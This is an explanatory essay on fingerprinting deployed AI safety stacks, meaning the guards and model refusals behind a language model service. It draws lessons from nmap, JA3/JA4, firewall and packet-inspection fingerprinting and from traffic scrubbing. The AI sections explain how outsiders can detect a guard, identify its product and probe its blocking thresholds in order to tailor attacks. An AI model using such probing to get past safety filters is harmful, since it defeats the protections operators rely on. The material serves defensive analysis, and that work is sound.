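# What network fingerprinting teaches about hiding the makeup of deployed AI safety stacks

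## What is an AI safety stack, and what does fingerprinting one mean?

An AI safety stack is the set of layers that determine whether a deployed language model answers a request. One layer is inside the model, which its developer has trained to decline certain requests. The others, called guards, are separate filters that check text going into or out of the model and can block it. Fingerprinting a stack means working out from its responses alone which layers it contains and how their operator has configured them.

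Fingerprinting is older than language models. Engineers and intruders have identified operating systems, encryption software and firewalls by small differences in how they respond, and defenders have tried to remove or disguise those differences. Companies that run language models now have to decide whether to do the same for their guards, and who should bear the burden if they do.

Closed models that companies serve through an API, an interface through which other software sends requests, mostly come with built-in safety mechanisms such as input and output filters (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025). That paper, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, is the proceedings of a meeting of researchers, engineers and policy specialists. It also reports a growing view that safety is at least as much a property of the system as of the model. If so, an outsider who knows the model's name still knows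 rather little about what the service will refuse.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's drafting tool to summarize the notes of a crisis call in which a patient spoke of self-harm. The tool sends the text to a gateway, a server that checks the tool's credentials and passes requests on to a model. An input guard checks the text before the model starts work. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which proposes such a guard, calls these filters the "synchronous first line of defense". "Synchronous" means that the request has to wait for the guard's verdict, and the wait can be noticeable. The paper gives an average of roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds for guards built on large language models.

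*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), a study from a company that sells guards, describes three ways that guards classify text. Hosted services from the large providers compute a risk score for a text and let it through if the score is no higher than a fixed threshold. Small classifiers built on BERT, an older and lighter kind of language model, do the same with an estimated probability of harm. The third design gives the text and moderation instructions to a second large language model, which returns accept or reject. Microsoft's filter for its Azure OpenAI service is a hosted service. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, it sorts text into four categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four levels of severity, from safe to high, and blocks text at the levels the customer has configured. The filter might well block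 the nurse's notes under self-harm, although nobody involved intends any.

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what happens next in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from many developers. If the input guard flags the prompt, the caller gets a "blocked message" that the customer configured, and Bedrock discards the model's work without charging for it. Otherwise, the main model writes an answer or its own refusal. An output guard then checks the text and can pass it on unchanged, mask sensitive details or replace it with another preset message.

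Many services send out an answer while the model is still writing it, which complicates the output check. The AI gateway from Redpanda, a data infrastructure company, holds each batch of text from most providers' models until the guard allows it. If the guard blocks a batch, the gateway sends the configured message instead and ends the stream, but it does not recall the text it has already delivered. The nurse could therefore read two sentences of a good summary and then a stock notice.

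The application is the last part of the stack. Microsoft's service returns an error, HTTP status 400, when it blocks a prompt, and marks a blocked completion with the label "content_filter". The application's developer decides how to handle each. The hospital's tool might show an apology, an error page or an empty box. There are therefore at least two kinds of outsider. A developer who calls the API directly gets codes, labels and token counts, while a nurse sees only what the tool displays, and may learn far less about the stack.

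The stack also changes over time, so a fingerprint may be out of date within months. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the only record is an error entry in the response. AWS automatically updates the models behind its guards and advises customers to keep testing them.

### Why two kinds of refusal read alike

A guard block is a refusal that a guard puts in place of the model's answer. A model refusal is one that the main model writes because of its training. The two can be nearly impossible for a reader to tell apart. In AWS Labs' *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the documentation of a programming library for Bedrock, the default message for a blocked answer begins "Sorry, I am unable to answer your question". This is a fixed string that the main model did not write. But developers also train their models to decline politely and in the first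 person, so both kinds of refusal end up using the same few phrases.

A results table that credits every refusal to the guard can overstate the guard's contribution. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested WildGuard, an openly available text guard, in front of two models and sent each pairing 100 disguised harmful requests. The guard blocked 28 to 30 of them, and the models refused another 34 to 44. The guard had therefore produced only 41 to 45 percent of the refusals that such a table would have credited to it. When the guard was allowed to check the undisguised requests, which no guard in real use could do, it blocked 98 and the models refused about one.

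Zhang and colleagues could separate the counts exactly because a guard block replaces the model's response and they knew the exact replacement string. Someone probing from outside does not know that string, but the operator does or can. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production guard that records its decision, the rule it applied and the policy version for every interaction.

Some companies choose to disclose when a guard has intervened. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers that safety classifiers accompany many of its Claude models, and that a classifier's block arrives as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a named policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". "Refusal" here means a guard block. Infor, a business software company, discloses more. In the example response in its *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*,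 one field names Amazon's guard as the product that intervened, and two more show whether it flagged the input or the output. If the application passes these fields on, nobody needs fingerprinting to learn what they contain.

### What an outsider may want to learn

When a service discloses nothing, an outsider may want to find out whether a guard is present, which product it is, and what its limits are. These are separate facts, and attackers, honest testers and customers want them for different reasons.

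Whether a guard is present matters to an attacker because, as *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) points out, the methods that get past a guard can differ a good deal from those that get past a model's training. The paper also reports that researchers who imitate attackers to test live systems often struggle to tell a guard's block from a model's refusal, though Hackett and Garraghan then detected guards from outside. A tester who cannot tell them apart cannot say which component needs repair. The hospital has the same difficulty. AWS's customer guide, *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, attributes refusals to the model's training, the provider's usage policies and the platform's own protections, and concedes that these mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need. The hospital may be able to change a setting if a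 configurable guard stopped the nurse's request, but it may need a different model if the model refused.

Knowing a product's name helps an attacker most when the product is public. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that many deployed guards are openly available models or adaptations of them; one, LlamaGuard3, had 335,571 downloads in March 2025. Anyone who learns that a service runs such a guard can download a copy and study how it works, and attacks designed for a known guard work better than attacks on an unknown one. A tester could use the same copy to check whether a failure comes from the product or from the way the operator installed it. Customers also benefit from knowing the name, because being told only that a service uses a guard is weak assurance of quality. *CorrectGuard* (2026) ran three open guards, from IBM, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI, and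 found that their accuracy differed substantially.

Limits are the inputs at which a guard's verdict changes from pass to block. They depend only partly on the product, since customers choose their own categories and thresholds, and an outsider can learn something about them without identifying the product. An attacker looks for harmful requests that fall just on the permitted side. A tester wants to know how many harmful requests the guard passes and how many harmless ones it blocks. Counting blocks is not enough to measure this because, as *Persona Guardrail* warns, error rates require examples whose correct label is already known. The customer wants to know whether ordinary work gets through. Kuamr and colleagues argue that no threshold suits everyone, because a stricter guard lets less harm through but reduces usefulness, especially in fields such as medicine and law, where legitimate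 text resembles the harmful kind. Limits are also the hardest of the three to keep secret, partly because every legitimate user runs into them.

### Fingerprints and anonymity sets

A fingerprint is a set of observable features that distinguishes one implementation from others. In active fingerprinting, the observer sends chosen probes and studies the responses. In passive fingerprinting, the observer studies only ordinary traffic. For example, a hospital might review a month of its own logs to see which requests failed and how. Active fingerprinting lets the observer test exactly what they want to know, but the operator can log each probe.

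The features fall into two groups. Surface signals are details of a response's form, such as its status code, headers, fixed wording or timing. The decision pattern is the record of which inputs a filter blocks and which it passes, whatever the block looks like. An operator can quickly reword a refusal message, but changing the decision pattern requires changing what the filter does.

Privacy research offers a measure of how well a stack is hidden. *Privacy Terminology* (Hansen and Tschofenig, 2011), a draft for the body that sets internet standards, defines anonymity as not being identifiable within a set of subjects, called the anonymity set. For a safety stack, the anonymity set is the group of possible configurations that an observer cannot tell apart. The larger this group is after the observer has finished probing, the better the stack is hidden.

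For example, suppose an operator uses one of three guard products or none for input, and chooses independently from the same options for output. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 configurations. If all are equally likely, the observer's uncertainty is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the configuration when each one halves the possibilities. Now suppose a signal reveals whether there is an input guard. Four configurations have none and twelve have one.

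- With probability 1/4 the answer is no. Four configurations remain, or 2 bits, so the observer has gained 2 bits.
- With probability 3/4 the answer is yes. Twelve remain, or about 3.585 bits, and the gain is about 0.415 bits.

The average gain is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.415, or about 0.81 bits, compared with a full bit for a signal that split the sixteen evenly. This average is somewhat misleading for defenders, because the signal removes only 0.415 of the attacker's 4 bits of uncertainty about operators with an input guard, but 2 bits for the minority without one.

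If the observer also identifies the input product, that removes a further log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, in the three cases out of four where there is one. The average is 1.19 bits, which added to the earlier 0.81 gives 2 bits, all of the uncertainty about the input side. Signals add up this way only to the extent that each provides new information. A status code that always accompanies the same fixed sentence adds no information once the observer knows the sentence.

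Real configurations are not equally likely either. Another draft of the same terminology, by Hansen, assumes an attacker who uses all available information to infer probabilities. If half of all operators ran one popular configuration and the rest were split evenly among fifteen others, the attacker's uncertainty before the first probe would be about 2.95 bits. The anonymity set would still have sixteen members, so counting them would overstate the protection.

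### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers generally hold that a system's security should not depend on hiding its design, which raises the question of whether an AI safety stack's should. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, one of which was that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Designers may still keep the design secret, but they should plan as though the opponent already has it, because a key is shorter and easier to replace than a widely used design.

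A safety stack has no obvious key. The guard's name is a poor one because the whole configuration in the example above amounts to 4 bits, compared with 128 for a common modern cipher key, and replacing a guard that has become known means testing a new one from the start. A threshold is easier to change, but each verdict reveals a little about where it lies, and a sound cipher does not leak its key through ordinary use. By Kerckhoffs's standard, a guard that works only while attackers do not know which guard it is has already failed. If a guard works tolerably well even when attackers know its identity, the remaining question is whether hiding that identity would usefully delay them or mostly inconvenience the nurse. Principle alone cannot settle this, and the longest record of people trying to hide what a system is made of comes from computer networks.

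## How did outsiders identify operating systems, TLS software and firewalls?

Two computers can follow the same protocol and still send recognizably different packets. A protocol standard specifies what machines must agree on to communicate but leaves much else to programmers, who make different choices and different mistakes. An outsider who has catalogued these differences can often identify the program that sent a packet.

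### Operating systems

The internet's two basic protocols are IP, which carries packets of data from one machine to another, and TCP, which joins packets into a reliable connection. The operating system contains the code for both, called the TCP/IP stack. To open a connection, a client sends a packet called a SYN, the server replies with a SYN-ACK, and the client acknowledges the reply. Each packet starts with a header, a set of fields that the sender's stack must fill in.

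*Hershel* (Shamsi, Nandwani and colleagues, 2016) gives four reasons why network stacks differ. Standards let programmers choose many default values, some passages are ambiguous, some programmers don't follow the standards, and no standard covers the response to a malformed request. Programmers can choose, for example, the window size (the amount of data a machine will accept before the sender has to wait for an acknowledgment) and the order of the TCP options (extras such as a timestamp).

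The network scanner nmap, released in 1997, turned such differences into a general method. Its creator, under the pen name Fyodor, described the method in *Remote OS detection via TCP/IP Stack FingerPrinting* (1998) and gave several reasons for wanting to know a machine's operating system. Many security holes exist only in certain versions, and an intruder whose first attempt crashes the target may not get a second. Someone could also scan 500,000 machines in advance, store the results, and pull out a list of victims on the day a new hole became public. A customer could check what equipment an internet provider used before signing a contract.

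Many machines of the time sent a banner, a greeting that named the operating system, to anyone who connected. Administrators could turn the banner off or put a false name in it, but few thought about the underlying packets.

Nmap looks at four main kinds of evidence. The window size alone could be enough to identify a system. AIX, IBM's version of Unix, was the only system Fyodor had seen use the value 16,165. According to Nmap's current documentation, operating systems are known to send more than 80 different values, though some systems use over a dozen. The order of the options also helps tell systems apart. Solaris and an early version of Linux returned the same options with the same values, but Linux put the maximum segment size first and Solaris put it last.

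Sequence numbers take more work. TCP numbers the data in each connection from a starting value that the stack picks, and nmap sends six SYN packets 100 milliseconds apart to see how that value changes. Many old stacks raised it in multiples of 64,000. Suppose that one adds exactly 64,000 for each new connection and that nobody else connects in the meantime:

- The five differences between the six replies are all 64,000, so their greatest common divisor is 64,000.
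- The rate of increase is 64,000 / 0.1 = 640,000 per second. Nmap records this as 8 × log₂ 640,000, or 154 after rounding.
- Nmap divides the rates by the common divisor and takes their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary. Here it is 0, so the next value is easy to predict.

A stack that picked its starting values at random would most likely produce a small divisor and a large deviation.

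The last kind of evidence comes from packets that no ordinary program would send. Packets carry flags, one-bit markers that indicate their purpose. One of nmap's probes has no flags set, and another has the flags for both opening and closing a connection. The standard specifies how to respond to some odd packets, but not every programmer followed it. For example, a stack should not reply when an open port receives a request to close a connection that does not exist, but Fyodor found that Windows, Cisco's systems and several others replied with a reset, a packet that breaks off a connection.

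Nmap then compares all the results with a file of reference fingerprints. Fyodor's example was the entry for versions 6.2 to 6.4 of IRIX, a Silicon Graphics operating system. To match it, the reply to the first probe had to have one of two window sizes and list its options in one particular order. For several probes, no reply also counted as a match, because a missing reply usually had more to do with the network than with the machine.

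Even with all these tests, nmap could not tell Windows 95, Windows 98 and Windows NT apart in 1998. Microsoft had changed the TCP/IP stack little between them, so the three systems formed an anonymity set against nmap, although no one had planned this as a defense.

Michał Zalewski's tool p0f works passively, reading existing traffic without sending packets of its own. It looks up features such as the window size, the order of the options and the time to live, a counter that each router reduces by one. Most stacks start the counter at 32, 64, 128 or 255, so a packet that arrives with 117 probably started at 128 and crossed eleven routers. Passive identification is harder than active, as Nmap's documentation explains, because the observer has to accept whatever communication happens. A p0f user will rarely see how a stack handles a nonsensical packet.

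### One packet per machine

Nmap suits a single network better than the whole internet. Shamsi and colleagues count at least 38 probes to identify an operating system, which in practice means well over 100 packets per machine. Some of the malformed packets set off intrusion alarms. At large sites, a load balancer, which shares incoming traffic among several servers, may also send consecutive probes to different machines and jumble the fingerprint.

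The tool Hershel sends one ordinary SYN and never acknowledges the reply. The server resends its SYN-ACK after longer and longer waits until it stops. The standards do not fix the first delay or the number of repeats, so the pattern of gaps between replies differs from one TCP stack to another.

The difficulty is that replies get lost. If a stack sends four replies with gaps of 3, 6 and 12 seconds and one goes missing, the observer sees gaps of 3 and 6, 3 and 18, 6 and 12, or 9 and 12, depending on which one it was. Users also change header values to speed up their connections. Hershel therefore does not look for an exact match. It scores each of the 116 stacks in its database and picks the most likely:

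score of stack *i* = P(observed gaps | *i*) × ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ if header feature *j* matches, πⱼ if it does not)

The first term accounts for every way the missing replies could have been lost. In the second, πⱼ is the assumed probability that a user or a device along the network path has altered feature *j*. If π were 0.1, a mismatch would make a stack nine times less likely than a match would, but would not rule it out.

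Shamsi and colleagues applied Hershel to a 2010 scan that had drawn replies from 37.8 million web servers. They then checked 1,000 random cases by hand against the text that the servers had sent with their web pages. They could settle 918 of these, and Hershel was right in 98 percent of them, compared with 47 percent for Snacktime, an earlier single-packet tool. The 98 percent is probably slightly too high, since it leaves out the cases that were too unclear to settle. Using Hershel instead of Snacktime moved about nine million machines from the Windows category to embedded devices, such as home routers.

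Some features were much more reliable than others. The window size disagreed with the stack that Hershel chose in about 30 percent of cases, and the scan found 3,815 different window sizes, while the database had only 51. The option order matched the chosen stack more than 99 percent of the time, allowing for options that users had switched off. These rates measure agreement with Hershel's own answers, not accuracy, but the contrast makes sense because people adjust the window size for speed and applications can change it too, while hardly anyone has a reason to reorder the options.

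An observer can recognize a system by its random variation if they know how it varies. Shamsi and colleagues measured idle machines in a laboratory and found that Windows Server 2003 switched between two distinct delay patterns, using one of them 68 percent of the time, while Linux 2.6 spread its delays over eleven points. They stored each system's whole distribution of delays as its fingerprint.

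### TLS software

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The client and server have to agree on how to encrypt before they can start, so the client first sends a message called the ClientHello. It lists the TLS versions and cipher suites (sets of encryption algorithms) that the client supports, along with extensions. The message is usually unencrypted, so anyone on the network path can read it. Most applications let a software library or browser engine build the message, and each library or engine has its own lists in its own order.

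Three engineers at Salesforce, John Althouse, Jeff Atkinson and Josh Atkins, released a passive method called JA3 in 2017. It takes five fields from the ClientHello, writes every value as a decimal number, and puts hyphens between values and commas between fields. Suppose that a client sends the following:

| Field | What the client offers | In JA3 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | TLS 1.2 (code 0x0303) | 771 |
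| Cipher suites | three suites, in order of preference | 49195-49199-156 |
| Extensions | site name, curves, point formats, signature algorithms, application protocol | 0-10-11-13-16 |
| Elliptic curves | two curves | 29-23 |
| Point formats | uncompressed | 0 |

The JA3 string is then `771,49195-49199-156,0-10-11-13-16,29-23,0`. JA3 reduces it to 32 characters with MD5, a function whose output changes completely if any part of the input changes. The string records that the client named a site but leaves out the site's name, so the same program tends to produce the same fingerprint wherever it connects.

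Suppose a second client has the same capabilities but places extension 16 directly after extension 0. Any server would treat the two clients alike, yet their JA3 fingerprints would have nothing visible in common. JA3 is therefore good for looking up a known program but poor at recognizing one that has changed slightly. It also cannot distinguish two applications that use the same library with the same settings, so it often identifies the library but not the application.

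JA3 lost much of its value for browsers once Chrome began to shuffle its extensions. In 2023, Althouse's company FoxIO published a successor, JA4, which sorts the cipher suites and extensions before hashing them. JA4 begins with a readable part, which for both clients above would be `t12d0305h2`, assuming that HTTP/2 comes first in their list of application protocols. It stands for TLS over TCP, version 1.2, a named domain, three cipher suites, five extensions and HTTP/2. Two short hashes follow, one of the sorted cipher suites and one of the signature algorithms and sorted extensions, leaving out two extensions that the readable part already reflects. Sorting keeps the fingerprint the same when the order changes, but it also discards that order, so JA4 can no longer tell our two clients apart.

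JARM, which Salesforce released in 2020, actively identifies servers. It sends a server ten different ClientHellos and records the cipher suite and TLS version the server selects each time, along with the extensions in its replies. The first 30 characters of the 62-character fingerprint encode the ten selections, and the other 32 are a hash of the extensions. Administrators can change which cipher suites a server prefers, so JARM reflects the configuration as well as the software. Two copies of the same program may therefore have different fingerprints, while a company that installs all its servers from one template may give them all the same one. This can help an investigator find every server that one group has set up.

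### Firewalls: verdicts and delays

A firewall sits between two networks, checks each packet against a list of rules, and either passes it or drops it. It is the closest precedent for a guard in an AI safety stack, because it filters traffic that other machines send and often sends none of its own. A scanner looking for an identifying header may find only the header of the machine behind the firewall, so observers had to study what the firewall did to other traffic.

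One way to identify a firewall was to observe which unusual packets it passed or dropped. In *Firewall fingerprinting*, Khakpour, Hulst and colleagues (2012) inferred a firewall's make from how it handled TCP packets with unusual flags, with the help of machine learning. *Denial of Firewalling*, Hulst's earlier master's thesis (2011), describes such experiments in detail. Hulst set up two software firewalls and a hardware one with the same 375 rules and sent them pairs of packets with odd combinations of flags. All the packets in a pair had the same addresses and destination port, so the same rule applied to them. One firewall passed every pair, whether or not it was tracking connections, while the other two dropped some. Administrators rarely write rules about flags, so the pattern of passes and drops mostly reflected the product.

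Since some administrators write such rules, Hulst also measured how long each firewall took to pass a packet. Many firewalls cache recent decisions, so the first packet in a series takes longer than those after it. The ratio between the two delays varied from product to product, which made it a useful clue. A classifier trained on these delays identified the right firewall about 94.6 percent of the time. When it also had to determine whether the firewall was tracking connections, which made six possible answers, it was right about 74 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing.

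These results come from favorable conditions. There were only three candidates, and the measuring machine had a direct cable to each. The method also needs a receiver behind the firewall to record what gets through. Hulst expected lower accuracy on a real network, where other devices add their own delays.

A web application firewall reads whole requests to a website and blocks those that match its rules for known attacks, much as an input guard checks a prompt before it reaches the main model. A tool called WAFW00F could tell 22 makers' products apart by comparing the responses to normal and suspicious requests. Operators could counter this by having the firewall replace every error, whether its own or the application's, with the same generic page. An outsider then could not tell whether the firewall had blocked the request or the application had failed on it.

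Schmitt and Schinzel (2012), in *WAFFle*, assumed a firewall of this careful kind and used response time instead. A blocked request never reaches the application, so the reply comes back sooner. Their tool first times a number of requests that are sure to pass and sets a boundary slightly below the fastest:

boundary = min(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) − ε

The small margin ε allows for a pass slightly faster than any seen so far. If the fastest pass took 130 milliseconds and the boundary is 125, a reply after 70 milliseconds means a block. A reply after 140 could be either a pass or a block that the network delayed, so the tool has to repeat the request. The method works because network congestion can slow a reply but cannot make the application finish faster.

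Schmitt and Schinzel tested this from a university in Germany against a web forum on a rented server in France. They sent 4,797 requests and set the firewall to label its blocks so they could check the tool's answers. The accuracy below is for a single measurement of each request.

| Where the firewall ran | Time between a block and a pass | Correctly classed |
|---|---|---|
| On its own, in front of the web server | 62.63 ms | 95.2% |
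| As a plug-in in the web server | 81.86 ms | 95.4% |
| As a library inside the application | 48.22 ms | 96.3% |

The experiment covered two free filters and one application. A blocked request gets a faster reply because the application doesn't process it, so the difference in response time is only as long as the processing time saved. That difference would be harder to measure on a site that answers almost instantly. Still, the tool relied on timing alone, and a single measurement was nearly always enough.

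Schmitt and Schinzel also had a different goal from Hulst. They wanted to learn what a firewall would block, rather than which product it was, because this would help an attacker look for gaps in its rules. Blocking the attacker's address would not reliably prevent this, since they showed that the browsers of unsuspecting visitors could take the measurements instead. They considered the best protection to be a set of rules without gaps, so that an attacker who learned the rules would gain nothing. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, but they admit that no realistic set of rules is perfect.

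### How inspection devices read ambiguous traffic

Deep packet inspection devices read the contents of traffic as well as its headers, including details such as the name of the website a user has requested. Network operators use them for security, and some governments use them for censorship. Many of these devices used to answer a forbidden request with a page that carried the manufacturer's name or logo. After lawsuits and press reports about Western products used by repressive states, many manufacturers switched to silently dropping packets or sending a standard reset. The spread of encryption also encouraged this change, because a device cannot insert a page into an encrypted connection. According to Xue, Huremagic and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting Deep Packet Inspection Devices by Their Ambiguities*, blocking with manufacturer-labeled pages fell by more than 85 percent in six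 years.

Xue and colleagues responded by studying how the devices interpret incoming traffic instead of what they send. A device that blocks by content must first interpret the packets, and the standards leave gaps here too. IP allows a sender to split a packet into fragments but does not specify what to do when fragments overlap and contain different data. One device may keep the earlier version and another the later. If only the earlier version contains a forbidden name, the first device blocks the request and the second does not.

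Some differences come from ambiguous wording in the standards. TCP has a rule for rejecting packets whose timestamps run backwards, with an exception for connections that have been idle for a long time, where the result of the check should be "invalidated". The developers of Snort, an open-source intrusion detector, took this to mean that the packet was invalid, so Snort drops packets that it should accept under the standard. Two other open-source systems, Zeek and nDPI, do not make the check at all, so a single packet with an old timestamp distinguishes them from Snort.

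To find more such differences, Xue and colleagues reviewed 31 earlier works on evading inspection, since a trick that fools one device but not another can also tell the two apart. They altered one detail of an ordinary connection at a time, which produced 2,621 candidate probes for unencrypted web traffic (HTTP) and 2,590 for encrypted traffic (HTTPS). They tried these on products they could already identify: four open-source systems, three commercial firewalls on free trial, and devices from eleven manufacturers that still sent labeled block pages.

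About 700 probes of each type gave varied and readable results. The team ranked them by entropy, the measure in bits from the example of the sixteen guard configurations, and discarded near-duplicates. The probes that split the products most evenly ranked highest. Ten probes were enough to distinguish all the known products, but the team kept the best 40 for each protocol.

The probes go to an ordinary web server on the far side of the device. For each probe, the team sends normal and altered requests for both a permitted site and a forbidden site, then compares the four results. If the altered request for the permitted site works as usual and the one for the forbidden site gets through, the device has misread the forbidden request and the probe scores 1. If the device still blocks the forbidden request, the probe scores 0. If the web server rejects the altered packets, the probe does not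 count. The 40 scores make up the fingerprint, and the device does not have to send any identifying data.

The team applied this to 11,467 servers over HTTP and 22,092 over HTTPS, in 73 countries, all behind equipment already known to block something. Under 1 percent of all pairs of servers had identical fingerprints, but more than half of the pairs on the same small stretch of the network did, as one would expect if neighbors sit behind the same device. The fingerprints fell into 203 clusters of at least 20 servers each. In one cluster, 97 percent of the servers returned block pages consistent with FortiGate, a commercial firewall, although they were in 13 countries. Servers in China fell into several clusters, which suggests that the country's filtering system is less uniform than researchers had assumed.

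The fingerprints were also stable over time. In a sample of about a thousand servers, only 6.5 percent of fingerprints changed by more than one score in 40 over two weeks. Zeek's fingerprint hardly changed across 43 releases and four years, and that of Suricata, another open-source system, changed noticeably only twice in more than five years. The team could test old releases only of open-source products, so it is less certain that the fingerprints of commercial ones are as stable.

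The method separates devices more easily than it identifies them. The team can name a cluster only if some of its devices still send a recognizable page, or if the team has a copy of the product to compare. Two devices on the same path produce a blended fingerprint, and a device that filters only outgoing traffic, as Russia's does, can't be detected from outside the country. Each probe takes about 140 seconds, and all 40 take an hour and a half. The team had to repeat measurements where blocking was erratic. Identical requests were treated differently 12 percent of the time in China and 16 percent in Turkey, compared with under 2 percent worldwide.

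A manufacturer could deliberately make its devices behave unpredictably, as Chrome does by shuffling its TLS extensions. Xue and colleagues doubt that any would. Chrome loses nothing by shuffling, but an inspection device that blocks at random lets through some of the traffic its owner bought it to stop.

### Incidental and functional signals

The comparison with Chrome suggests a distinction between incidental and functional signals that matters for anyone who wants to hide a system. Incidental signals come from details of an implementation that its makers could change without changing what the system does for its users, while functional signals follow from the system doing its job. As a rough test, a signal is incidental if two competing products could swap the feature that produces it and both still work as their owners intend.

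| Signal | Kind | What hiding it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Order of TCP options or TLS extensions | Incidental | Sending the same items in another order |
| Name or logo on a block page | Incidental | Changing the page |
| Window size | Mostly incidental | Changing a number, perhaps at some cost in speed |
| List of cipher suites | Partly functional | Adding or giving up ways to encrypt |
| Early reply to a blocked request | Functional | Delaying the reply or doing needless work |
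| Which requests get through | Functional | Blocking or passing the wrong requests |

A surface signal can be functional, and a decision pattern can contain habits. Response time in WAFFle was a functional surface signal, because the firewall's job was to keep certain requests from reaching the application, and blocking them saved time. Snort's handling of old timestamps was part of a decision pattern, but it was an error that its developers could correct without weakening the product.

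Manufacturers could not standardize how inspection devices interpret overlapping fragments without making some of their products less accurate. Operating systems resolve overlaps in different ways, and a device that interprets the fragments differently from the machine behind it will be wrong about what that machine receives.

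## What did scrubbing and normalization hide, and what did they break?

If one device has already removed the overlap between packet fragments, an inspection device does not need to know how each machine behind it would resolve that overlap. Around 2000, two research groups independently built devices that could do this by rewriting packets on the link between a site and the internet. Such rewriting can scrub outgoing responses, removing features that identify their source, or normalize traffic, putting it into one standard form so that every component behind the device interprets it the same way. In practice, one change can do both, because a detail that varies between systems can both identify a system and cause an inspection device to misinterpret traffic.

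### The fingerprint scrubber

*Defeating TCP/IP Stack Fingerprinting* (Smart, Malan and Jahanian, 2000) describes a scrubber built into the kernel of the FreeBSD operating system. It ran on a gateway between a trusted network and the internet. All traffic had to pass through this one machine, so the method did not suit a site with a second link to the outside. The scrubber standardized whole classes of detail in the traffic instead of blocking only nmap's probes, because Smart and colleagues also wanted to stop scans that nobody had written yet.

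The scrubber keeps a short record of each TCP connection and discards any packet outside a connection that began with the usual SYN, SYN-ACK and ACK exchange. Many of nmap's probes, such as the packet with no flags, do not open a connection, so they never reach their target.

The scrubber alters TCP options less, because some of them make connections faster. Selective acknowledgment, for example, lets a receiver report exactly which data is missing. The scrubber leaves the options in place but sorts them into one fixed order, with any it does not recognize at the end. This sorting would have removed the difference Fyodor described between Solaris and an early Linux.

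When a connection opens, the scrubber stores a random number for it. The scrubber adds this number to the sequence number of every packet that leaves the site and subtracts it from the acknowledgment number of every packet that comes in. Suppose a machine starts one connection at 64,000 and the next at 128,000, and the scrubber picks 5,000,000 for the first and 2,700,000 for the second. An outsider sees 5,064,000 and 2,828,000, and can't tell from them that the machine's starting numbers rise in fixed steps of 64,000. When the outsider's computer acknowledges the first with 5,064,001, the scrubber changes this back to 64,001, the correct value for the machine, so neither end has to be modified.

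In the IP header, the scrubber clears rare combinations of the bits that request special handling and a reserved bit that should always be zero. If the next link can carry a packet whole, the scrubber also clears the "don't fragment" flag, which stops routers from splitting the packet. It reassembles fragments and keeps the older data where they overlap.

The last changes concern ICMP, the protocol for error reports and pings (small requests that a machine answers with an echo). An error report quotes the start of the packet that caused the error. The standards require it to include the IP header and at least 8 bytes after it but allow more, and nmap used the varying length as a clue. The scrubber cuts the quoted data to 8 bytes.

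The scrubber also limits how often ICMP messages leave the site, because operating systems set different limits or none. In a demonstration, an outsider sent a ping every 20 milliseconds, and the scrubber released replies only if they were at least 50 milliseconds apart. The outsider therefore received every third reply, or one every 60 milliseconds. A machine with a stricter limit would still stand out, because the scrubber cannot supply missing replies.

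### What the tests measured

Smart and colleagues ran nmap against FreeBSD, Solaris, Windows NT and Linux machines in their laboratory, and against websites and campus computers and printers. Nmap consistently identified the operating systems without the scrubber, but could not identify them even approximately with it in place. For the FreeBSD machine, nmap went from a correct match to 14 wrong guesses from three vendors, mostly versions of AIX or Solaris. The scrubber achieved most of this effect by enforcing the handshake and reordering the options.

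nmap's wrong guesses showed that its existing database, then a little over 450 fingerprints, no longer fitted the scrubbed traffic. They did not establish a large anonymity set, because that would also require evidence that FreeBSD and Linux looked alike through the scrubber, and the paper lists nmap's guesses only for FreeBSD. Someone could have set up a scrubber at home and recorded new fingerprints of the machines behind it. They could have used the window size, for example, since the paper describes no change to it.

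The scrubber slowed traffic only slightly. Smart and colleagues compared it with plain forwarding and with a full proxy, which ends the outsider's connection, opens a second one to the machine inside, and copies data between the two. A proxy hides the inner machine's TCP behavior too, but it has to do all the work of both connections.

| Gateway | Throughput into the site | Connections per second |
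|---|---|---|
| Plain forwarding | 87.06 Mbps | Similar to the scrubber |
| Scrubber, all functions on | 87.00 Mbps | About 2,700 |
| Full proxy | 86.53 Mbps | About 300 |

The throughput column is not very informative about the scrubber because even the slow proxy could fill the 100 Mbps link. The number of connections is more informative, but it somewhat overstates the scrubber's advantage because the proxy was an old design that started a new process for every connection. Smart and colleagues admit that a proxy written for speed would have done better.

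In *Protocol Scrubbing*, Watson, Smart and colleagues (2004) removed the bottleneck by testing on a gigabit network. They also tested a companion program, the TCP scrubber, which keeps a copy of incoming data until the machine inside has acknowledged it. If the sender retransmits the same stretch with different contents, the TCP scrubber overwrites it with the original. Copying large packets took noticeably longer than forwarding them, but total throughput was only slightly below that of a computer that only forwarded packets. With many short connections, the TCP scrubber again performed almost as well as that computer, while a web proxy did much worse. Speed was therefore not a strong argument against scrubbing, at least on gigabit networks.

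### Clues outside the scrubber's reach

Timing was harder to disguise than packet contents. Two common versions of TCP, Tahoe and Reno, recover differently from a lost packet, so an outsider could tell them apart by pretending that a packet had gone missing and timing the recovery. Smart and colleagues considered adding small random delays, but these would have slowed everyone's traffic without hiding large differences. A few hundredths of a second of random delay would not hide whether a system resends after a tenth of a second or a full second. The scrubber also leaves retransmission to the machines behind it, so the gaps that Hershel later measured would presumably have passed through unchanged.

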